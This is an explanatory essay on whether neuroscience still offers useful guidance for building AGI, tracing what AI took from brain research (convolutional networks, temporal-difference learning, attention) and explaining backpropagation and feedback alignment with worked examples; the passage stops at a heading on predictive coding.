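# Whether neuroscience still offers useful guidance for building artificial general intelligence

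## What brain science could give to the builders of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. AI has been connected to neuroscience from the start. Researchers built the first artificial neural networks as rough models of nerve cells, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT descend from those networks. But most of the recent gains in the strongest systems of 2026 came from larger networks, more data and better engineering, and little of that work began with a finding about brains.

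Researchers who want to reunite neuroscience and AI call their programme NeuroAI. It serves both fields, since AI also gives neuroscientists tools for analysing data and models to test. For AGI builders, the narrower question is whether studying brains still yields ideas, data or measurements that would help them build AGI sooner, or at all.

### Neurons, artificial networks and training

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when enough signals arrive close together, sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. It passes the signal on at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes that strength. Neuroscientists call this change synaptic plasticity. An essay on NeuroAI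 in The Transmitter, an online neuroscience magazine, points out that the same idea is central to modern artificial neural networks.

An artificial neural network keeps a bare outline of all this. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w play the part of synaptic strengths, and b is an adjustable constant. The output y goes on to other units, layer after layer. Training is the search for good weights. The network starts with random ones and produces an output for some example; a formula, the loss, turns the distance between that output and the correct one into a single number L. Backpropagation, the standard method, then computes how much each weight contributed to L, and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that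 lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The small number η sets the step size. For a large language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict the next word or word fragment. After a huge number of these rounds, and some further training on what people want from an assistant, developers generally freeze the weights and release the model.

The outline leaves out a lot. Brains contain many kinds of cell connected in a very intricate network, and *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) starts from the premise that this complexity could show how to improve AI. According to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), neurons also fire at irregular times, whereas a computer chip runs on a clock, and a synapse can be so unreliable that it transmits only one signal in ten. Some of these features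 may contribute to the brain's intelligence, while others may just be limitations of living cells.

### Three levels of description

A scheme usually credited to the vision scientist David Marr describes a brain at three levels: the problem a circuit solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. For an owl hunting in the dark, the problem is to find where a rustle comes from. Sound reaches the nearer ear first, so one algorithm is to try different delays between the signals from the two ears until they line up. In barn owls, the mechanism consists of nerve fibres of different lengths, which delay the signals, and neurons that fire most when two delayed signals arrive together.

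An engineer with two microphones can borrow the owl's problem and algorithm and ignore its nerve fibres, but she would still have to change the numbers. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, observes that the owl's hearing depends on time differences produced by the shape of its own head.

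Researchers look to the brain for guidance at different levels, and Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the 2023 paper, focuses on the problem the brain is solving. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into its loss functions, with different functions for different areas, switching on at different stages of development. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from one simple loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text.

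In discussing energy use in 2023, Zador and colleagues considered both the brain's algorithms and its physical mechanisms. Brains use recurrent circuits, in which signals loop back, and can adjust the right connections even when the outcome arrives much later. Engineers, they wrote, lacked an efficient way to do this. Neurons also use far more energy when they spike than when they are silent, and those in the cortex may spike less than once a second. An algorithmic improvement, such as a better loss function, would run on the machines AI companies already own, whereas savings from rare spikes depend on hardware that can exploit them.

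### Borrowing, copying and measuring

Borrowing a principle from the brain means finding out how some part of it does its job, stating the idea in general terms, and rebuilding it in software or silicon. The first step is hard because, according to an essay in The Transmitter, complex systems are not easily understood with the tools neuroscientists commonly use. Builders also have to guess which of the part's features make it work.

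Copying the system means reproducing a whole brain, or a large piece of one, from a connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them) and knowledge of how each part behaves. An emulation reproduces the brain's own causal parts and their interactions, while a simulation reproduces some of the brain's activity or the animal's behaviour by whatever internal means. In principle, someone could emulate a brain without knowing why it is intelligent, so the difficulty is in measurement rather than theory. Researchers have a complete connectome of a fruit fly's brain, but not of a human's.

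Even without studying how the brain works, a builder can also use it as proof that general intelligence is possible and as a benchmark for energy use. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the brain remains the only known system that is intelligent in the full, general sense. It runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to take a power station's worth of electricity. But this doesn't explain how the brain works or show whether a digital chip could ever do the same on so little power.

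Sceptics often reply that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* gives two responses. The first is that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. The second, quoted from a NeuroAI paper, is that aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, while a major goal of AI is to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. The first response is fair, but the second proves less than it seems to, because a machine can reach human-level performance by methods no human uses, as chess programs did long ago.

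### What AGI has to be able to do

How much neuroscience can still offer depends a good deal on the definition of AGI. In 2023 Zador and colleagues equated it with human-level intelligence, including physical abilities, so an artificial chess player should be able to walk to the shelf, take down the set and put out the pieces. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an earlier report on the National Science Foundation workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and describe intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that "actual" general intelligence may require embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body through which a system senses and changes its surroundings. One participant, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan,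 titled his statement "Retiring 'AGI'".

If AGI means intellectual work only, a system that proves theorems, writes software and drafts contracts could qualify without being able to pick up a cup. Research on how animals move would then matter only if thinking turned out to depend on moving. If AGI also requires physical skill, today's robots are too clumsy to qualify, and animals are the obvious place to look for ways to improve them. Under either definition, a system could use an enormous amount of electricity and still be an AGI, so research on energy efficiency mainly affects who could afford to build one and how many copies could run.

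### AI in autumn 2026

Neuroscience can only fill gaps that current systems still have. Zador and colleagues, in a draft of 1 October 2026, grant that language models pass professional examinations, write and debug working code and solve open problems in mathematics. In mid-November, according to the Russian news report 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 helped to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of the speed-up that quantum computers can offer. "Helped" leaves open how much of the proof came from the model. But according to the October draft, the most capable robot in a typical home is the vacuum cleaner, and no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most deployed models also still do not learn from experience once training ends. The 2023 judgement that language models struggle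 with basic causal reasoning and physical common sense predates several generations of models, so it cannot support a claim about today's models without fresh tests.

### The case for NeuroAI

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote a 2023 paper with 26 co-authors, including many neuroscientists and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They began with how neuroscience had shaped AI in the past. Studies of the cat's visual cortex led to convolutional networks, for years the standard design for image recognition, and studies of animal learning led to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Zador and his co-authors conceded that the guidance AI still gets from neuroscience often rests on findings decades old, and that exchange between the fields had become far less common. They saw this as a missed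 opportunity, though a sceptic could see it as a sign that AI has already taken what it could use.

Their other argument comes from evolution. Sensorimotor circuits, which link perception to movement, have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old by an estimate they quote from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and it works only because the older circuits support it. They inferred that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller. They therefore proposed the goal of passing an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave like its living counterpart.

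Since 2023, AI systems without an animal's motor skills have solved open mathematical problems, so at least some abstract reasoning can be built before a mouse's dexterity. The case for animal research as a way to develop physical skill still holds, but there is now less reason to think it is a necessary step toward reasoning.

The workshop behind the 2026 report brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers. Zador and colleagues name three gaps there that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close:

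- Physical interaction: AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table".
- Learning: a doctor improves with every patient, while an image classifier trained at one hospital gets worse at another and cannot correct itself.
- Efficiency: the need for energy and data limits who can build AI and where it can run.

Researchers who want AI to draw on neuroscience think the gaps in current AI are architectural and that brains evolved to solve these problems. They add that nearly all the investment goes into one design, the transformer (the network type behind today's language models), which companies train on fixed collections of data and test mostly through language. Yet animals navigate, learn and decide without language, and in humans the brain's language network is anatomically separable from the systems for other kinds of thought. These researchers also think this is a good time to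 draw on neuroscience, because neuroscientists can now record from thousands of neurons at once, switch chosen cell types on or off with light, and consult the fly's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons.

Zador has similar hopes. The host of a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) summarized them as improving data efficiency by studying development and evolution, learning from how animals coordinate many objectives, and using spikes to save energy.

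The gaps in current AI do not show that neuroscience is the remedy. Scaling alone may not teach a robot to clear a table, but engineers have other options, such as better hands, better simulators or a training method that wasn't taken from an animal. Brains prove that a solution exists, but whether studying them is a quick way to find one has to be shown case by case. The report acknowledges that scaling may well go on producing gains, and it presents its programme as a complement to industry's work.

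### The case against, and positions in between

Opponents of brain-inspired AI take their slogan from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) summarises the lesson as being that building human knowledge into AI agents can limit them in the long run, and that computational approaches tend to work better than brain-inspired ones. The lesson is bitter because success does not centre on human understanding. It applies most strongly to writing the contents of a mind into a program by hand, and less to borrowing a way of learning. A learning rule taken from the brain would fit Sutton's advice well enough if it kept improving with more data and computing power.

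*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, suggests why borrowing from the brain might stop being useful. Digital computers easily perform a far richer range of mathematical operations than biological networks do, so engineers who limit themselves to what neurons can do give up options and gain nothing in return. Computing hardware also improves much faster than neuroscience advances.

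Ankit Patel holds posts in neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine and in engineering at Rice University. At a National Academies workshop in March 2024, he said that building powerful models no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He wanted a higher funding bar for experiments that promise to advance AI, and he urged neuroscientists to focus on clinically useful knowledge, for example in deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression.

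This is a claim about where grant money should go, and Patel still saw several ways neuroscience could help AI. He agreed that it would help to better understand the inductive biases humans have evolved (structure present before learning starts, which makes some solutions easier to find). He suggested that large datasets mapping stimuli to brain responses could be used to pretrain vision systems. He also thought the brain's ability to learn from few examples was worth studying to make algorithms more efficient. He and Zador both think human learning contains something AI lacks, and they disagree partly about how readily a reviewer should believe that a given experiment will find it.

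*The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, by Huckins, reports much the same split in a panel discussion at Stanford that October. Dan Yamins, who works in both psychology and computer science, argued that AI doesn't need to follow the latest neuroscience. James Landay, a computer scientist, replied that the brain runs on 20 watts and asked whether it could suggest new algorithms that use less energy. His argument is about the cost of energy, which a builder with enough money can ignore for a while.

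Kim Stachenfeld, who works at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that neuroscience-inspired AI was "not really super what's going on" in current practice. Duarte also accepts that recent AI owes surprisingly little of its machinery to neuroscience, but still wants a wider exchange between the two fields.

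David Sussillo takes a similar position. He is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, with an appointment at Stanford, and he was one of Zador's co-authors in 2023. His interview of 27 October, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), traces how the fields diverged and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. Some leaders in the field predict AGI within a few years. If they are right, most of that long-term help would come too late to build the first AGI, though it might still make later ones cheaper.

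## What AI took from neuroscience, case by case

In the October 2026 draft of their workshop report, Zador and colleagues claim that each of AI's major leaps began with a specific insight from a specific finding in neuroscience. The cognitive scientist Sam Gershman reviewed much of the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

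To settle whether a finding in neuroscience led to an advance in AI, one would need to know what biologists had found, what engineers did with the finding, and whether the engineers would have made the advance anyway. Resemblances between brains and AI systems aren't enough, because the dispute is about causes. Nobody can test directly what engineers would have done without the finding, but the dates and what the engineers left out provide some evidence.

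How much AI took from neuroscience also depends on what counts as neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes at length the ideas AI took from the field, in which it includes psychology and the study of behaviour. Its four authors all worked at DeepMind, a company founded on the idea that building intelligent systems and understanding the brain are one project. If neuroscience means only the study of cells and circuits, some of these ideas came from psychologists instead.

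### The artificial neuron

By the 1940s physiologists knew that a neuron's spike is all or nothing. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, used this fact to model the neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, a threshold of 2 gives the logical operation AND, and a threshold of 1 gives OR. Networks of these units can therefore compute logical functions.

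In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which could learn its own weights. If the unit's output is y and the correct answer is t, each weight changes according to its input x:

w ← w + η(t − y)x

A correct answer changes nothing, and a wrong one changes only the weights whose inputs were active.

Shimon Ullman, a vision researcher, pointed out in *Science* in 2019 that when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations. AI's founders naturally looked to them for ideas. But a single unit in an artificial neural network is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is also ordinary statistics. Ronald Fisher used such a sum in 1936 to tell species of iris apart, so someone would probably have arrived at the unit without physiology.

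It's harder to be confident about neuroscience's role in the decision to connect many such units and let the whole network learn. According to Hassabis and colleagues, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in a movement called parallel distributed processing were the first to see what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence. Most AI researchers at the time were writing programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules. The brain gave the movement's members a reason to keep working on networks while networks were unfashionable, and that may have mattered more than any single finding about neurons.

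Engineers took very little else from the cell itself. The Algorithmic Bridge says that deep learning still uses essentially the 1943 model of the neuron, although a real neuron may be about a hundred times more complex, and calls it a mistake to ignore this complexity. The complexity is real, but more complicated units wouldn't necessarily make networks work better, since an engineer can often get the same computation from a larger number of simple ones.

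Hassabis and colleagues name one later idea borrowed from neurons. Neurons fire with a good deal of randomness, and this motivated dropout, a 2012 technique that switches off a random subset of units for each training example so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Here too, the idea could have come from outside neuroscience, because adding noise during training was already a familiar way to stop a model from memorising its data.

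### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

The convolutional network is the strongest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and in 1959 they described "simple cells", each of which responds to a particular pattern of light in one small region of the visual field, its receptive field. They later described "complex cells", which respond to a similar pattern over a wider area, as if they pooled the outputs of several simple cells.

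Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into his neocognitron in 1980. One layer of units detects small features, such as short edges. The next pools neighbouring detections, so the exact position of an edge matters less. Further pairs of layers combine smaller features into larger ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this kind, called a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. After 2012, with faster chips and much larger sets of labelled images, convolutional networks became the dominant method in computer vision.

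The operation that gives them their name is

y_ij = f(Σ_pq w_pq · x_(i+p, j+q) + b)

where x is the image, i and j pick out a position in it, and p and q run over a small patch around that position. The weights w_pq don't depend on i or j, so every position uses the same ones. Suppose the image is 100 × 100 pixels and a unit looks at a 5 × 5 patch around each pixel. If all 10,000 units had their own weights, the layer would need 250,000 of them, leaving aside the constants. With shared weights it needs 25.

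Weight sharing, which made convolutional networks practical to train, assumes that the receptive fields in a layer are shifted copies of one another. Gershman went back to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper and found that the cells it describes contradict this assumption. Their receptive fields had different shapes, some symmetrical and some not, and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Many cells responded to only one eye, while a few responded to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

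An engineer who wants to find the same digit anywhere on a page has an obvious reason to use the same detector everywhere, even without knowing any neuroscience. Fukushima, however, based his repeated layers of detecting and pooling on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats, and no other work in computer vision was clearly about to produce a similar design. Engineers might well have found it eventually, but borrowing from biology seems to have saved them years.

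### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning drew on psychology. A dog that has learned that a tone precedes food will salivate at the tone. If a light then regularly precedes the tone, the dog starts to respond to the light as well, even when no food follows at this stage. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and it is hard to explain with any theory in which animals learn only when a reward arrives.

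Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on models of such experiments in the early 1980s, and Sutton published the general method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, in 1988. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it computes an error δ and corrects its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

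V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The learner can make this correction before it knows the final outcome, because it uses its next prediction in place of that outcome.

In the dog's case, let the tone already have a value of 0.8 and the light a value of 0.2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The light comes on, the tone follows, and there is no food yet, so r = 0. Then

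δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52

and the light's value rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.252. The light has gained value from the tone alone, as in second-order conditioning.

Hassabis and colleagues call the development of TD methods "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. Gershman accepts the connection but thinks it was weak. He compares Sutton and Barto's first major paper on conditioning, from 1981, with a chapter they wrote in 1990. Both rest on largely the same experiments, yet only the later one uses TD learning. He argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, Sutton and Barto would have had it in 1981. In between, they had done the engineering work of figuring out what problem a reward-seeking learner has to solve.

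In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of positions a few moves later, which is close to TD learning. So engineers would probably have reached TD learning without psychology, though perhaps in a less general form.

The biological evidence came later, in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical dopamine. The neurons fired when the animal received unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. δ follows the same pattern. If a cue is worth 1 and a reward of 1 follows, with nothing further to expect, δ is 0; if the reward never comes, δ is −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match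 in 1997. The idea had gone from psychology to AI and then to neuroscience, where it became one of the most influential theories of what dopamine does.

This influence continues in today's models. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models, and *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) names Proximal Policy Optimization as the most common method. In its usual form, that method relies on a learned value estimate and on errors like δ.

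### Experience replay and the hippocampus

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, using errors much like δ. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to become unstable. DQN therefore stored each experience, which consisted of what was on the screen, what it did, what reward it got, and what came next. It trained on random samples of these experiences, a technique called experience replay. This made the samples less alike and let DQN use each experience many times.

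Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of mammalian memory "directly inspired" DQN's experience replay. According to those theories, the hippocampus records new events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest, and the cortex learns slowly from the replays. They liken DQN's store of past experiences to "a very primitive hippocampus".

The dates make it hard to accept that experience replay came from memory research. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, was already using the technique under that name in 1992, to learn more from each trial and so need fewer of them. The paper on complementary memory systems that Hassabis and colleagues cite for their account came out in 1995. Even without Lin, anyone who trained networks on shuffled data would have had good reason to shuffle a game's frames too. But DeepMind's founders knew the memory research well, and it may have made a smaller but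 useful contribution by persuading them that an existing technique was worth building a system around.

Memory research deserves more credit for a less famous method, episodic control. In 2007 the theorists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of its surroundings does best to repeat whatever worked before in a similar situation. DeepMind researchers built an Atari player on this principle in 2016. For each possible action, it looked up the most similar screens in its memory, averaged the best scores that had followed from them, and chose the action with the highest average. It outperformed standard deep reinforcement learning systems early in training, as the theory had predicted.

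### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary TD learning estimates the average return. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, its estimated value settles around 5, the same as for an action that always gives 5. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built a system that learned the whole range of possible returns instead, and it scored better on Atari games.

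One way to do this is to use many learners that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose one of them adjusts three times as much after a positive error as after a negative one. It settles where the two balance:

3 × (10 − V) = 1 × (V − 0), so V = 7.5

A learner with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A population of optimistic and pessimistic learners encodes information about the spread of rewards that a single average cannot.

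If the brain did something similar, a reward of a given size should make some dopamine neurons fire more than usual and others less. Dabney and other DeepMind researchers tested this with neuroscientists at Harvard, using recordings from mice, and published the result in 2020. The neurons did respond this way, in a pattern that fitted a mix of optimistic and pessimistic reward predictions.

Zador and colleagues list this work among neuroscience-inspired ideas that have become concrete in reinforcement learning. But researchers built the algorithm without the mouse data, which came later and only gave them some reassurance that the method was sensible.

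### The dispute over attention

For today's language models, the most important question is whether attention, the transformer's central operation, came from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues say it draws on the principle that the cortex must direct the brain's limited processing resources to relevant inputs. Rao and colleagues also say that human attention inspired it.

The attention mechanism first appeared in machine translation. Translation networks at the time compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. The list couldn't hold all the information in a long sentence, so the translation went wrong towards the end. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) were trying to fix this problem in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*.

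Their solution was to keep a separate list of numbers h_j for each source word and let the network look back at all of them. Before it writes output word i, a small network gives each source word j a score e_ij for how relevant it is. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the weights produce a blend of the source words:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights vary smoothly with the scores, backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

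Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75, a large gain. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

Bahdanau and colleagues explain all of this in terms of the bottleneck. They cite no work in neuroscience or psychology, and they use the word "attention" in only one short passage. Later recollections, collected in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, are consistent with this. Dzmitry Bahdanau remembered his English exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He said that earlier papers in cognitive science hadn't influenced the idea. Yoshua Bengio, who added the name "attention" late in the writing,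 said he knew of such work in cognitive science and neuroscience, and of neural networks that attended to parts of an image. But he traced his own insight to how people translate, a few words at a time.

Neuroscience may still have had an indirect influence. Hassabis and colleagues say that primate vision, which moves its focus from place to place, inspired networks that process an image in a series of glimpses. One of the papers they cite for this, from 2010, is the one Bengio had in mind. So neuroscience may have made "attending" a familiar idea in his laboratory, but that is a much looser influence than a specific finding leading to a specific insight.

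The mechanism also differs from what Zador and colleagues describe. A brain attends selectively because it can't process everything in full, whereas the translation network scores every source word for every word it writes. Translating a 40-word sentence into another of the same length therefore takes 1,600 scores, which Bahdanau and colleagues listed as a drawback. The transformer, introduced in 2017, applies attention throughout the network, and in its standard form the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This design suits chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, but it would be a poor way to save computation.

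Bahdanau thinks attention was inevitable once graphics chips were fast enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, has claimed priority for a system he described in 1991, which later researchers showed is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the transformer's attention. Since two independent routes led to nearly the same operation, it is hard to argue that either depended on brain science.

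Even more importantly, Rao and colleagues concede that AI researchers independently discovered how much a language model can learn from predicting the next piece of text. At the time, neuroscientists were still looking for evidence of a theory some of them hold, that the brain learns by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) thinks neuroscientists should now investigate whether the principles behind generative AI, including attention, also operate in the brain.

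### Does past influence predict future influence?

Even if neuroscience contributed as much in all these cases as Zador and colleagues say, AI might have no more to gain from it. When a preprint of the 2023 NeuroAI paper appeared in 2022, sceptics argued online that neuroscience had mattered less and less to AI over time. They noted that DeepMind had once made brain science a prominent part of its message and had gradually stopped, probably because its major results didn't depend on it. Meanwhile, simple systems kept improving with scale, beyond what most of their critics had expected.

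The historical cases fit that pattern. The clearest influence came from experiments in 1959, and more recent advances have weaker links to neuroscience. But far more people work on AI now than in 1980, so neuroscience could supply as many useful ideas as ever and still account for a smaller share of the total. Its influence may also have declined because few people could carry ideas from one field to the other. Hassabis and colleagues observe that many early pioneers worked in both fields, and that the two have since grown apart. Zador and colleagues say that biological insights can "lie dormant for years" because nobody able to build them understands why they matter.

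Another reply is that ideas from the brain take decades to produce results. In *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, one speaker compares them to seeds, some of which might one day scale into something more powerful. The visual cortex is the obvious example. The neocognitron came 21 years after Hubel and Wiesel's first paper, LeCun's digit reader came after 30, and the networks that transformed computer vision came after more than 50. But much of the later delay was due to a lack of data and computing power, which today's laboratories have in abundance, so an idea that works should now produce results much faster. The argument is also too easy to make, because any period without results can be described as growth.

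A fairer test is the 2017 prediction by Hassabis and colleagues that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable". Their promising examples included networks with a separate memory to read from and write to, and elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights while a network learns something new. Nine years later, Zador and colleagues report that most deployed systems still don't learn after training, and that developers make up for missing memory with document search and very long inputs. They regard these as workarounds for a design flaw. That may be right, but the brain-inspired solutions have been available for years, and developers have mostly chosen something else.

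The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI left biology too early. In its account, aircraft designers could abandon flapping wings because they had aerodynamics, which applies to both birds and planes, while AI has no comparable theory of intelligence. But engineers often build things before they understand them, as they did with steam engines, which pumped water out of mines long before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

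Gershman attributes the weak record to the fact that nobody can read a principle directly from a neural recording. Researchers have to know what sort of pattern they are looking for, and many of their best ideas about that came from outside biology. They got a way to think about efficient coding in the senses from information theory, and models of how networks store memories from statistical physics. This complicates another claim by Hassabis and colleagues, that AI got the idea of retrieving a memory from a fragment of its content from neuroscience. They cite a 1982 paper by John Hopfield, a physicist whose model drew on the physics of magnets.

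Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is some evidence that the algorithm is on the right track. Hassabis and colleagues make a similar argument and add that such a match could help a laboratory decide where to put more effort, even if the algorithm isn't yet performing well. TD learning and distributional reinforcement learning both pass this test. But Gershman warns that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient. Backpropagation shows why it isn't necessary. Many neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could carry it out, so a laboratory that had insisted on a match with biology would have given up the method that now trains almost every large AI system.

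## How brains learn and remember, and whether machines can use it

When an action goes wrong, a brain has to work out which of its trillions of synapses to change, and by how much. This is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. Brains probably solve it differently, and understanding how might let engineers train AI systems more cheaply, or train kinds of system that backpropagation handles badly. Brains also keep learning for a lifetime without losing most of what they know, while most AI models stop learning before anyone uses them.

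### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Take a network with one layer of hidden units between its input x and its output y. The matrix W₁ holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and W₂ holds the weights from the hidden units to the output. If t is the correct output, then

h = f(W₁x), y = W₂h, e = y − t, L = ½‖e‖²

An output weight multiplies the activity of one hidden unit, so changing the weight changes the output in proportion to that activity:

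∂L/∂W₂ = e hᵀ

The first layer affects the loss only through h. The chain rule therefore takes two steps, from the loss back to h and from h back to W₁:

∂L/∂h = W₂ᵀe

∂L/∂W₁ = (W₂ᵀe ⊙ f′(W₁x)) xᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element, and W₂ᵀ is the transpose of W₂, which maps from output units back to hidden units. A deeper network repeats this step for each layer.

Suppose the input is 1, two hidden units have incoming weights of 0.5 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. The hidden activities are 0.5 and 1, and the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the correct output is 1, the error e is −1. Multiplying e by the outgoing weights gives −2 for the first hidden unit and 1 for the second, so the first should become more active and the second less. With a step size of 0.1, the incoming weights become 0.7 and 0.9, the outgoing weights become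 2.05 and −0.9, and the output rises from 0 to 0.625.

### Why a brain could hardly do this literally

The error in the example travelled back through the weights 2 and −1, the same ones that carried the signal forward. Software can use a stored number in either direction, but a synapse passes signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections to carry the error back. The weight transport problem is how each of these connections could match the strength of its forward partner, and keep matching it as learning changes them.

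Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, name it as one of two serious objections. The other is that backpropagated errors move through the network without affecting its units' activity, whereas known feedback in brains changes neurons' activity.

Timing is also a problem. Backpropagation needs a forward pass and then a separate backward pass, but *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that neural circuits run continuously, without clearly separate phases for acting and learning. Each layer of the network also has to keep a record of its activity until the error comes back, and by then a brain is already dealing with the next sight or sound.

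Brains might still compute something close to a gradient by other means, so researchers have looked for learning rules that drop one or more of these requirements but can train a deep network.

### Feedback alignment

Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed in 2016 that the return path does not need the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces W₂ᵀ with a matrix B of fixed random numbers:

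ΔW₁ = −η (Be ⊙ f′(W₁x)) xᵀ

The rule for the output weights stays the same. In the example, if the random return weights are 1 and 0.5, the hidden units receive −1 and −0.5 instead of −2 and 1. The sign is right for the first unit but wrong for the second, whose incoming weight rises when it should fall. The output still improves, from 0 to 0.285, because the other changes more than make up for this mistake.

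Random feedback works because the forward weights adapt to it. The return weight of 0.5 makes the second unit more active whenever the output is too low, so the ordinary rule raises that unit's outgoing weight, from −1 to −0.9 in this one step and eventually above zero, after which the feedback has the right sign.

In a variant called direct feedback alignment, the output error goes straight to every hidden layer, through a different random matrix for each layer. Bartunov and colleagues note that both versions still need a separate channel to carry positive and negative errors, which neurons may have no good way to provide.

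### Predictive coding

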